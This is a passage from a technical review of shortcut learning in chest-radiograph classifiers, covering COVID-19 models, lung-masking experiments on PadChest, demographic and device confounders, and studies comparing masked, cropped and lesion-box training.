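If a network trained on the Valencia dataset relied on projection, this would have lowered its score in the external test on the web dataset, where the association between AP views and COVID-19 was reversed. In the Valencia dataset, 58.1% of the images in the COVID-19 collection were AP views, against 4.7% in PadChest, so a rule that labels every AP view positive would have an AUC of about 0.77. In the web dataset, 26% of the images in the Cohen collection were AP views, against 40% of the NIH images, so the same rule would have an AUC of about 0.43.

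Two ordinary hospitals are more likely to share a confounding signal, as Zech had expected for the word PORTABLE. Roberts and colleagues warn developers that a network may associate severe COVID-19 with the AP view instead of with the lungs. They also recommend testing on radiographs from before the pandemic, when no patient had COVID-19. A network that flags the bedside scans among them is responding to something else.

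### What later reviews concluded

Roberts and colleagues searched for studies published up to 3 October 2020 and found 2,212, of which 61 passed their checks on relevance and documentation. Of these, 22 dealt with diagnosing COVID-19 from chest radiographs, while others dealt with CT scans or patients' prognosis. None of the models was fit for clinical use. The reviewers rated 54 of the 61 studies as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and 47 had done only internal tests. Of the 13 that claimed an external test, one had tested its network on images used to train it.

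Harkness and colleagues retrained three published models on COVIDx to classify radiographs as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no pneumonia. They tested the models on radiographs from a hospital trust in Leeds and on an external set assembled from two public collections.

| Model | Accuracy on COVIDx | Outside set | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
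| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |
| Always answering "COVID-19" (calculated) | – | 35% | 45% |

In Leeds, none of the models did better than a program that gave the same answer for every patient. Shortcuts are not the only reason, because of the 4,305 contest images labelled as pneumonia in COVIDx, only 264 had carried that label in the NIH collection, and the rest showed other findings such as fluid or masses. The patients without pneumonia in COVIDx were also all healthy, while those in the new tests could have other lung diseases. The models therefore faced a harder task than the one they had learned. The Leeds result is more informative than the result on the outside set, which was also confounded by source because its COVID-19 images came from one collection and the rest from another.

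These failures probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. In 2025, Selby and colleagues still named shortcut learning as a major reason the pandemic had produced so few usable models.

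DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute patients both with and without the disease. Dhont and colleagues did this by training four networks only on images from Valencia, each paired with a laboratory test from the same day. The networks detected 59% to 71% of the positive cases, and 65% to 76% of their positive predictions were correct. They performed about as well on COVIDx, which was not used in training. Some of the Valencia patients probably had mild infections that leave no trace on a radiograph, so no classifier could have detected every positive case.

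## Chest radiographs with the lungs removed

Erasing the lungs had hardly lowered COVID-Net's accuracy, but its training images came from several collections, and almost any part of a radiograph can reveal which collection it came from. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on PadChest, whose images all come from one hospital in San Juan de Alicante, Spain. They trained networks to detect five findings: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis (part of a lung that has lost its air), pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and effusion (fluid in the same space).

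To remove the lungs, the researchers needed to know where they were in each image. They used CheXmask, a public set of lung outlines that a segmentation network had drawn. Each outline comes with an estimate of its *Dice score*, which measures how well it overlaps with the true lungs:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

$A$ is the area inside the drawn outline and $B$ is the area of the real lungs. Sourget and colleagues kept only images with an estimated score above 0.7 and dropped side views and images with unusable labels, which left 93,203 images. The threshold is lenient, because at a score of 0.7, 30% of the lungs lies outside the outline if the two areas are the same size.

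The researchers made five versions of every image. One was the full radiograph. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle around both lungs, which also hides most of the heart. The other two kept only the area inside the outline or the rectangle. For each version, they trained five DenseNet-121 networks on different portions of the data and averaged the results. The networks had already been trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers adjusted only the last block of layers and the final scoring layer.

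### Scores without lungs

The networks did well on all five versions when the test images had the same masking as the training images. The AUCs for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia with the rectangle blacked out.

For comparison, Sourget and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the patient's year of birth and sex and the radiograph's projection, all taken from the records. Its AUC was 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.72 for effusion, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks had higher AUCs than this baseline on every finding, even with the lungs removed from the images.

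The formula used earlier for the arm radiographs, with the same assumptions, can roughly estimate how much the baseline leaves unexplained. For pneumonia, the baseline AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a separation of 0.36 standard deviations, and the network's AUC of 0.74 corresponds to 0.91. The square root of the difference between their squares is 0.84, so other information in the lungless images would give an AUC of about 0.72 on its own. For effusion, raising the AUC from 0.72 to 0.85 would require other information that gives an AUC of about 0.80 on its own. Some of this other information may still be age, because a plain logistic regression assumes that the log odds of disease change linearly with birth year, while a network can learn a curve.

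How the researchers split the data might also have contributed. They describe an 80/20 split of the images and do not mention keeping each patient's images together. If some patients had images in both the training and test sets, a network could have scored higher on the test by recognising a body from the training set that was labelled with the same disease.

This kind of test does not always produce high scores. Sourget and colleagues repeated it on photographs of the retina, in which doctors look for glaucoma at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 on full photographs, 0.58 when they blacked out the disc along its outline, and 0.44 when they blacked out a rectangle around it. However, that collection had only 1,345 images, so the networks had far fewer examples from which to learn faint cues.

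### Whole-image networks tested on partial images

Sourget and colleagues also took the networks trained on full radiographs and tested them on the masked versions. For effusion, they report an AUC of 0.86 with the lungs removed along their outline and 0.47 with only the lungs left. For all five findings, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

The networks may have ignored the lungs, but there are two other possible explanations for this result. One is that effusion lies around the lung and appears white, so a segmentation network may outline only the dark, air-filled part. Removing the lungs then leaves the fluid in view, while keeping only the lungs removes it. A network that had correctly learned to detect fluid would therefore score well on images without the lungs and badly on images with only the lungs. The AUC of 0.91 on images that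 kept the whole rectangle also fits this explanation.

The other reason is that a pair of lungs on a black background looks unlike anything in the whole-image networks' training data. The networks trained on lungs-only images scored at least 0.85 for effusion on such images, so the images contain usable information, although some of it may be in the shape of the lung outline. The whole-image networks failed to use this information. They may have depended on the surroundings, or the abrupt black edge may have disrupted their feature maps. DenseNet-121 has a large receptive field, so the black background can affect feature values even at the centre of a lung.

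Sourget and colleagues measured how much each mask changed the network's internal description of an image, the 1,024 averages from which it calculates its scores. They compared the descriptions $u$ and $v$ of a full image and its masked version by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two descriptions have the same proportions. The mean similarity was 0.90 with the lungs removed along the outline, 0.89 with only the rectangle left, 0.83 with the rectangle removed and 0.76 with only the lungs left. The lungs-only images were therefore the most unusual for the network, which may explain some of their low scores. Similarity is a poor guide to diagnosis, though. In the retina experiment, removing the disc hardly changed the description.

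### Enlarging the mask

Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks step by step and retested the whole-image networks at each step to find out how far from the lungs the useful information lay. A setting called the dilation factor controlled the enlargement, and at a factor of 300 the mask covered their entire example image.

Sourget and colleagues blacked out the lungs and a growing margin around them. The scores for most findings did not fall much until the margin reached a factor of 100 or more, when little of the image was left. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until the image was completely black. When they instead kept the lungs and a growing margin and blacked out the rest, the scores did not come close to those on full images until the margin reached a factor of 50. They concluded that the networks may have used features near the lungs and sometimes at the border of the image.

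As the mask grows, the corners and sides of the image disappear last. Like the border strips in Maguolo and Nanni's experiment, they contain parts of the body as well as markers and text, so the enlarged masks can't show whether the information lies outside the patient.

The mask also carries information. It grows outward from the original lung outline, so it covers the whole image sooner for a patient with large lungs than for one with small lungs. If pneumonia changes the size of the outline, because the patient can't breathe in deeply or because the segmentation network misses the clouded areas, then a classifier can use the amount of black in the image as a cue. Such a cue can be strong. In the retina experiment, when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one group of patients, the AUC of the networks trained on discs alone reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement.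 Nobody enlarged the chest masks for one group only, so the effect there must be weaker, but a test on the black shapes alone, without the radiographs, would have measured it.

### Disease outside the mask

Masking only the lungs along their outline leaves an enlarged heart visible, so a classifier can score well on that finding without a shortcut. The rectangle is a stricter test because it hides most of the heart. It also compensates for some errors in the outlines. If fluid has pushed up the lower edge of the outline on one side, the healthy lung on the other side still sets the bottom of the rectangle, so the rectangle covers the fluid. It should also hide pneumonia inside the lungs, unless the outline missed a large area on both sides.

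Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 images. For each combination of finding and version, they chose one image that the network had scored high, one near the median and one it had scored low. The 30 images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five findings, and Sourget and colleagues report that the resident identified two of them. Both were in images masked along the outline, and one was an enlarged heart.

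This makes it unlikely that the masks left much obvious disease in view. It is weaker evidence that the networks used information with no medical meaning, because the resident and the networks had different tasks. A resident names a disease only after seeing a sign of it, while a network can raise its AUC by giving slightly higher scores to patients who are old, frail or lying in bed. The resident could have noticed all of this without writing "pneumonia". Asking him to rank pairs of masked images would have been a fairer comparison. He also was not told the projection, and he commented on one image that the diagnosis would depend heavily on it.

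### Age, sex and build

The baseline shows that age, sex and projection predict all five findings in PadChest to some extent. They can explain the scores on images without lungs only if a network can read them from a radiograph. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested whether networks can read several such attributes. Their main data came from 1,296 patients who developed acute respiratory failure in hospital, and they also used CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection. They trained a DenseNet-121 to predict each attribute and reported these AUCs.

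| Attribute | Respiratory failure patients | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female sex | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age of at least 60 or 63 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of at least 30 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Black race | 0.66 | – | – |
| Medicaid insurance | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

Some of the weaker results probably come from other attributes. Age alone predicted insurance with an AUC of 0.70, exactly what the network achieved.

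Jabbour and colleagues had removed solid black borders from the images, so their networks could predict sex, age and high body mass index without the dark frame. The heatmaps for sex highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades, and those for age highlighted bones and joints. Much of this anatomy lies outside the lungs and would remain visible under Sourget and colleagues' masks, especially the one that follows the lungs' outline. Body fat, which probably revealed a high body mass index, is also visible along the sides of the chest. The PadChest baseline did not include build, so build could account for part of the gap between the baseline and the networks.

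A diagnostic network may not use an attribute even if the attribute can be read from the image. To test for such use, Jabbour and colleagues built training sets in which an attribute and the diagnosis always coincided, for example with every heart failure patient female and every other patient male, or the reverse. The two were unrelated in the test set, and also in a training set of similar size that they used for a comparison network. Linking the diagnosis to sex during training lowered the AUC for heart failure from 0.81 to 0.66 among the respiratory failure patients. For pneumonia, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert.

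The networks clearly used sex when it perfectly predicted the label. No hospital's data contain such a perfect correlation, and a weaker one should have a weaker effect. Linking heart failure to pacemakers did no measurable harm, although only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker and the error bars were wide.

Age, sex and build are a different kind of confounder from a side marker. Pneumonia is more common in older people at other hospitals too, so a network that infers age from the bones may keep some of its accuracy there. But it would still be estimating the patient's risk without detecting signs of the disease.

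### Tubes, pacemakers and other diseases

Medical devices outside the lungs can also reveal a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues pointed to chest drains as a shortcut for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a later paper on a model trained on images and text, cites an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.940 on NIH images with drains and 0.770 on those without. A drain passes through the chest wall, so part of it can remain visible after the lungs are removed from the image.

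Sourget and colleagues found a similar case in their own saliency maps. They used SHAP, which divides an image into patches and measures how the network's output changes as patches disappear and reappear. Patch $i$ receives the credit

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all patches and $f(S)$ is the output when only the patches in $S$ are visible. The fraction weights each combination so that $\phi_i$ is the average effect of uncovering patch $i$ over every possible order. The number of combinations is enormous, so the researchers estimated the result from 1,000 evaluations per image. On one full radiograph, a pacemaker raised the score for an enlarged heart. The heart itself also contributed, so the network used the shortcut alongside the proper sign.

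A network can also use one disease as a cue for another. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a normal radiograph while keeping the patient otherwise similar. In every diagnostic model tested, adding one disease changed the predicted probability of all the others. A model called Ark+ relied on such cues least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these changes may have occurred because the program altered more of the image than the disease it was meant to add. An enlarged heart often accompanies fluid around the lungs (effusion), so a network could predict effusion from a heart that the mask had left in view.

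### Signals outside the patient

The SHAP maps of images without lungs sometimes highlighted patches at the very edge, far from the heart, even when the finding was an enlarged heart. Sourget and colleagues could see no reason for the network to use these areas. This is the most direct sign in the study that the networks used the border, but it comes from selected examples. SHAP also shows only which areas contributed to a prediction, and a patch at the edge can contain part of an arm as well as a letter.

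The researchers prepared the images in a way that left several signals at the border, including black padding. During training they mirrored images at random and rotated them by up to 45 degrees, so a network would have gained little from which side a marker was on. The presence of a marker, its style or the word PORTABLE could still have helped. Some of these signals would correlate with the projection, which the baseline already includes, but others, such as those reflecting the habits of a particular ward, would not.

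Scanner noise is harder to assign to a region because it covers both the patient and the background. Ben Ahmed and colleagues give the example of an X-ray machine reserved for a COVID-19 ward, whose signature would mark every patient there as positive. Something similar could happen within the hospital that supplied PadChest. Freezing the early layers probably didn't prevent it, because a model in the New York hip study identified scanners almost perfectly using filters learned entirely from everyday photographs.

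Sourget and colleagues' design can therefore show that a classifier can score well without the lungs, and the baseline rules out recorded age, sex and projection as a simple explanation for the whole score. The resident's reading makes visible disease outside the mask less likely. But the design can't separate the effects of build, devices and unrecorded signs of frailty from those of markers, text and padding, because every lungless image contains both the rest of the body and the background. Separating them would require a second mask that follows the outline of the body. A network trained only on the area outside that outline would measure how much the background helps classification, setting aside any clue from the mask's shape. Another trained only on the body without its lungs would measure how much the rest of the body helps.

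### Effects of earlier training

A network's earlier training may affect how much it relies on these signals. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network on the two public collections, then trained it to detect pneumonia in their own patients, using data in which pneumonia was not linked to the attribute under study. They froze all its filters and retrained only the final layer to detect heart failure, using data in which heart failure coincided with older age. The AUC on a balanced test set was 0.84, compared with 0.66 when they trained every layer on the skewed data. The test set had only 111 patients, and the intervals just overlap (0.73 to 0.92 and 0.54 to 0.77), but their paired comparison supports a real difference.

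Sourget and colleagues report that Haynes and colleagues found COVID-19 classifiers could still tell sick from healthy patients when the lungs were removed from the images, especially if the classifiers had no earlier training on a related task. A network that starts with filters for lung disease probably gains less from using the area around the lungs. A small drop in score after the lungs are covered can also mean that the network performed poorly on intact images, so that score has to be considered too.

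### The test on images from another hospital

If the networks trained without lungs relied on practices at the hospital that supplied PadChest, they should do badly on images from other hospitals, and those trained on lungs alone should do better. Sourget and colleagues tested all five kinds of network on 22,004 images from the NIH collection (ChestX-ray14). The mean AUCs were as follows.

| Trained on | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
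|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs removed, rectangle | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Lungs removed, outline | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Full images | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Lungs only, rectangle | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Lungs only, outline | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The networks trained on images without the lungs performed close to chance. Those trained on only the lungs, cut out along their outline, did little better, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.60. Taken at face value, this would mean that restricting a network to the lungs doesn't improve its performance at a new hospital and may worsen it.

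The comparison can't support that conclusion, because Sourget and colleagues tested every network on full NIH images. For a network trained on lungs against a black background, these images added shoulders, a heart and a side marker, none of which it had learned to interpret or ignore. Its low score could come from the change of hospital or from the lack of masking. The same is true of the networks trained without lungs, so their failure is not good evidence of hospital-specific shortcuts either.

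Only the networks trained on full images were tested on another hospital's images without a change in masking. Their AUCs for effusion and pneumonia were 0.72 and 0.62, almost the same as those of the regression on birth year, sex and projection in PadChest (0.72 and 0.60). The match may be a coincidence, since the patients and labels differ, but a network could reach these scores without learning much about lungs. Testing the lungs-only networks on NIH images masked in the same way would have shown whether they had learned more.

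## Cropping or masking chest radiographs to the lungs

Sourget and colleagues' test at another hospital did not settle whether masking helps. Other researchers have compared restricted and whole chest images more directly, using several localisation steps that differ in what they remove.

### From a box to a marked lesion

The simplest method is a *box crop*. A segmentation network labels every pixel as lung or not lung. Software then finds the highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost lung pixels, crops the radiograph to the rectangle they define and resizes the result to fit the classifier. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) used a box crop in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* to remove dates, letters and arrows near the corners. The crop removes most of what lies outside the patient but keeps the heart, the spine and some of the upper abdomen. Because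 the lungs narrow towards the top, it also keeps two upper corners that can contain part of the shoulders and occasionally a marker.

An *exact lung mask* blackens everything that the segmentation network did not label as lung. If $x(p)$ is the grey level at pixel $p$, and $m(p)$ is 1 inside the lungs and 0 elsewhere, the classifier receives

$$x'(p)=m(p)\,x(p)$$

Developers often crop the image afterwards. The mask removes markers, text, shoulders and the heart, except where they overlap the area labelled as lung. It leaves the contrast and noise inside the lungs and adds a sharp outline that was not in the radiograph. The outline's position depends on the hand-drawn masks used to train the segmentation network. Many of the masks used in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* (Bassi and Attux, 2022) leave out the part of the lung behind the heart, so any pneumonia there would also be removed.

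A *loose mask* adds a margin. The usual method is dilation, which includes every pixel within a distance $r$ of the lung area $M$:

$$M_r=\{\,p:\ \lVert p-q\rVert\le r\ \text{for some } q\in M\,\}$$

Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) first eroded each mask by 5 pixels to remove specks, then dilated it by 15 pixels for a tight version and by 50 for a loose one. The loose version brings back the roots of the lungs, part of the heart and some of the chest wall, along with any text or marker within the margin.

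Lesion-level training keeps the whole image. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, had radiologists draw boxes around signs of disease and trained a detector, CheXDet, to reproduce the boxes. One part of the detector proposes boxes that might contain a lesion. Another adjusts their edges and gives each box a probability for every finding. For each finding, the highest probability among the boxes becomes the radiograph's score.

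A marker in the corner remains in the detector's input and can still affect the features inside a box through their receptive field. But the detector's training penalises misplaced boxes as well as wrong diagnoses, and the marker gives little information about which rib is broken.

### Masked and whole images from the same sources

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, used a merged collection like those that had misled many COVID-19 classifiers. The Cohen collection supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) contest supplied 2,000 of the 2,175 other images. The researchers trained three convolutional networks to sort radiographs into COVID-19, other lung opacity and normal. They gave one version of each network whole images and the other version lungs that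 had been cut out with a margin of a few pixels, then cropped and resized.

Masking lowered the F1 score for COVID-19 from 0.94 to 0.83 in one network, from 0.91 to 0.78 in the second and from 0.86 to 0.83 in the third. Scores for normal images hardly changed. The drop could mean that the masks hid a shortcut, but they may also have hidden some of the disease.

Teixeira and colleagues tested how well the masks hid an image's source by training networks to identify it. The best F1, averaged over the Cohen and RSNA images, fell from 0.93 on whole radiographs to 0.78 on masked ones. For RSNA images alone, it was still 0.91 after masking, but always answering "RSNA" would give 0.84, because 386 of the 536 test images came from RSNA. The Cohen images are more informative. Their F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.65, while always answering "Cohen" would give 0.37. The masks therefore removed much of the information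 about the source, but much remained. Some of what remained may be signs of disease, since most of the Cohen images show COVID-19 and none of the RSNA images do.

Teixeira and colleagues regard a different experiment as their main result. They split the data so that the COVID-19 images came from the Cohen collection in one half and from two smaller collections in the other, then trained on each half and tested on the other. With masked images, the AUC reached 0.90. They conclude that the network was identifying COVID-19 rather than the source of the images. But each half also contained 1,000 negatives from RSNA, so a network could have learned to recognize RSNA images in training and used that to identify negatives in the test. Teixeira and colleagues did not run this experiment on whole images, so it can't show whether masking helped.

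Their heatmaps are more useful than most because they are averages over the whole test set, not chosen examples. The maps for the networks trained on whole images strongly highlighted the upper corners, where printed text usually is. The maps for the masked networks highlighted the lungs, which was almost inevitable because everything else in the images was black.

Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, found that scores rose after masking. They used 18,133 images from 7,629 patients in the UK's national COVID-19 collection, most with text in the border, and cleaned them step by step. The AUC for COVID-19 was 0.72 on the raw collection and 0.75 after they removed abdominal and side views. When they trained separate networks on AP and PA images, the AUC was 0.81 for both. After they masked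 everything outside the lungs, it rose to 0.88 for AP images and 0.82 for PA images.

In the last step, the only one that used the same radiographs before and after, the researchers blackened everything outside the lungs, cropped the images so that the lungs filled more of the frame, and evened out the contrast. The better contrast or the larger appearance of the lungs could account for the gain. Staff label the non-PA images "AP", "sitting" or "supine", so the text removed from the AP group was more informative, yet that group gained more. Either the network had relied on the text less than the example heatmaps suggest, or the other changes more than made up for losing it.

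Miao and colleagues took 10,486 images from the NIH collection, chosen to include about 2,000 normal radiographs and enough examples of five findings. They isolated the lungs with MedSAM, a general-purpose medical segmentation model that they had tuned on 292 chest images from an Indonesian hospital. They then trained two network designs on whole, tightly masked and loosely masked versions of the images, changing only the mask. The AUCs below are averages over five random splits of the data, which were the same for every version.

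| Finding | DenseNet-121, whole | Tight | Loose | ResNet-50, whole | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Nodule | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| Pneumonia | 0.706 | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| Oedema | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.912 |
| Fibrosis | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.782 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.802 |
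| No finding | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Most of the differences are tiny. Masses and nodules, which are compact and usually lie within the lungs, were as easy to detect with a tight mask as without one. The score for pneumonia fell by about 0.02 with the tight mask in both designs and recovered most of that with the loose mask. The tight mask may have cut off clouded lung at the margins or hidden signs that the patient was lying in bed, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

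The researchers emphasise that the loose mask helped ResNet-50 recognise normal images, with a significant rise from 0.772 to 0.791. DenseNet-121 did slightly worse on the same task with the same masks, so the benefit may not be general.

Miao and colleagues split the data by image, so some patients probably had radiographs in both the training and test sets. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison because every version used the same splits. But a whole radiograph offers more ways to recognise a patient than the lungs alone, so the overlap could have favoured the networks trained on unmasked images.

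### Tests at outside hospitals

None of these comparisons between masked and whole images tested the classifiers on a hospital absent from the training data, where hiding a shortcut ought to help. Bassi and Attux did so on a small scale. They trained a 201-layer DenseNet with and without an exact lung mask to distinguish COVID-19, pneumonia and healthy lungs, and tested both versions on the same 150 radiographs. The COVID-19 images came from Hannover and the others from Stanford, and neither hospital had supplied training images.

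The AUC was 0.917 with the mask and 0.906 without it. Estimated accuracy was 76.1% with the mask (95% interval 69.5% to 82.6%) and 71.7% without it (64.6% to 78.6%), a difference of about seven images. The intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence in favour of masking. The test was also confounded by source, since all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital and all the rest came from the other.

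The results for lesion-level training are much clearer. Luo and colleagues collected 34,501 chest radiographs from a clinical archive. Two radiologists from a group of ten labelled each image for nine findings and drew boxes around the lesions, and a senior colleague settled disagreements over the boxes. The researchers trained CheXDet on the boxes and a DenseNet-121, which they call CheXNet, on yes-or-no labels for the same images. On internal test images, the two models did not differ significantly when trained on at least 40% of the training data. The table gives both models' AUCs on the same images from two outside collections.

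| Outside collection | Finding | Yes-or-no labels | Lesion boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH images relabelled by Google | Fracture | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| | Nodule or mass | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| | Pneumothorax | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| PadChest | Fracture | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| | Nodule | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| | Mass | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| | Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| | Tuberculosis | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Pneumothorax | 0.83 | 0.85 |
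| | Aortic calcification | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | Effusion | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The gains are significant for all three findings in the NIH images and for the first four listed under PadChest. The largest gains are for fractures and nodules, which are small and can appear in many places. The boxes made no difference for an enlarged heart, which is easy to see and always in the same place. This is consistent with the suggestion by Compton and colleagues that a network needs a shortcut less when the disease is obvious.

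The two models also differ in design, and CheXDet received images 768 pixels wide instead of 512, which could help with fine fractures. But sharper images should also have helped at the home hospital, where the two models' scores were level. Results from a version of CheXDet trained on only a fifth of the data make this explanation even less likely. Its AUC for fractures was lower than that of CheXNet trained on all the data in the internal test (0.86 against 0.93), but higher at the outside hospitals (0.66 against 0.51, and 0.74 against 0.55). This version of CheXDet probably learned less about the home hospital and more about fractures.

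More images with yes-or-no labels did not help as much as boxes did. Adding 179,919 radiographs from CheXpert to CheXNet's training data left its fracture AUC at 0.51 on the NIH images and raised it only to 0.58 on PadChest. CheXNet's performance on nodules in PadChest got worse.

What CheXNet had used in place of fractures is unknown. Luo and colleagues mention the hospital markers that other researchers had found, but they did not cover or swap any markers themselves, so the shortcut could equally have been inside the patient. CheXDet's scores also fell at the outside hospitals, and Luo and colleagues suspect that it still used shortcuts, though less than CheXNet did.

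Karki, Kantipudi and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, compared a box crop with an exact mask for a network that distinguishes drug-resistant from drug-sensitive tuberculosis. They trained it on patients from several countries and tested it on 236 held-out patients from Belarus, half of whom had resistant disease. With the box crop, the AUC was 0.73 in cross-validation on the training countries and 0.55 on Belarus. With the mask, it was up to 0.79 in cross-validation, and 0.60 or 0.65 on Belarus, depending on which patients they trained on.

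That looks like a gain of at least 0.05 in a new country, but the test is small. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.60 from 118 patients of each kind is uncertain by about ±0.07, although a comparison on the same patients is somewhat more precise.

Belarus may not have been entirely new to the network. Karki and colleagues describe a training set of 760 patients with resistant disease and 760 without, none from Belarus. But their table lists only 534 patients with resistant disease from the other countries. The difference of 226 is exactly the number of Belarusian patients with resistant disease who remained after 118 went into the test set. Unless the table is wrong, the network trained on Belarusian radiographs, though presumably not those of the test patients.

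The designs of these comparisons differ as follows.

| Comparison | Same test images for both versions | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Teixeira and colleagues, whole or masked | Yes | No |
| Teixeira and colleagues, swapped COVID-19 sources | Masked images only | For the COVID-19 images, but not for most negatives |
| Aslani and colleagues, last cleaning step | Yes | No |
| Miao and colleagues, whole, tight or loose | Yes | No |
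| Ben Ahmed and colleagues, box crop | Cropped images only | Yes |
| Bassi and Attux, whole or masked | Yes | Yes |
| Karki and colleagues, box or mask | Yes | Yes, with the doubt about Belarus |
| Luo and colleagues, labels or lesion boxes | Yes | Yes |

### Lungs, shapes and scrambled pixels

The tuberculosis study also shows how much confounding signal can remain after masking. A laboratory test determines whether the bacteria resist drugs, and nobody knows how reliably a radiograph can show resistance. Any real signs are therefore faint at best, while the patient's country is a strong confounder. In the study, 197 of the 218 Indian patients had drug-sensitive disease, compared with 15 of the 129 Romanian patients.

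The pair-counting method used for the pneumonia study gives an AUC of about 0.81 on the patients from outside Belarus for a model that used only the country, or 0.87 if the training set included the 226 extra Belarusians. The masked network's AUC of 0.79 is no better than either figure.

Karki and colleagues then trained networks on images from which they had removed information. Their examples start from radiographs already cropped to a box around the lungs, so every version lacks most of the original border.

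| What the network received | Cross-validation AUC | Belarus AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs only | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Everything in the box except the lungs | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Shape of the lungs, with no grey levels | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Whole box, pixels scrambled | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Lungs only, pixels scrambled | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Surroundings only, pixels scrambled | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Scrambling moves every pixel to a random position, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the distribution of light and dark. Using only that distribution, the network reached an AUC of 0.63 on images from the training countries and 0.50 on images from Belarus. Drug resistance is very unlikely to be visible in a scrambled image, so the network must have learned something about where the images came from.

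The first two rows cast more doubt on masking, because in both tests the network that received only the lungs did no better than the one that received only their surroundings. Bassi and Attux point out that a network trained without the relevant part of an image may learn faint peculiarities it would otherwise have ignored, so the second row doesn't show what a whole-image network uses. But even with the film's outer border removed, the area around the lungs held enough information for a network to do as well as one that received only the lungs.

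Karki and colleagues got a similar result when they trained simpler classifiers on 104 standard features of shape, brightness and texture, calculated once from the lungs and once from the rest of the image. The best of these, a support vector classifier, scored higher with the surroundings than with the lungs in cross-validation (0.745 against 0.722) but lower on the Belarus data (0.583 against 0.628). A random forest scored about the same with either input on the Belarus data. The Belarus differences are too small to rank the inputs with much confidence.

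The researchers also trained a network to identify the country. On images with everything but the lungs masked out, it was right for 85.7% of patients. Always answering "Georgia", the most common country, would be right for 36%. Evening out the contrast lowered the accuracy only to 82.6%.

Differences in disease between countries don't seem to explain this. A classifier given the radiologists' 20 recorded findings, such as cavities and nodules, identified the right country for 35.2% of patients, and adding demographic data raised that to 59.3%. The rest presumably comes from machines, settings and processing, which leave traces that neither a mask nor a crop around the hip can remove.

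### What a mask reveals and what it discards

The lung shapes alone gave an AUC of 0.61 in cross-validation, so a mask's outline can be a confounder. An exact lung mask blacks out the heart but follows its edge, so a network can still estimate the heart's size from the gap between the lungs. The outline may therefore reveal the projection even after all markers and text are removed.

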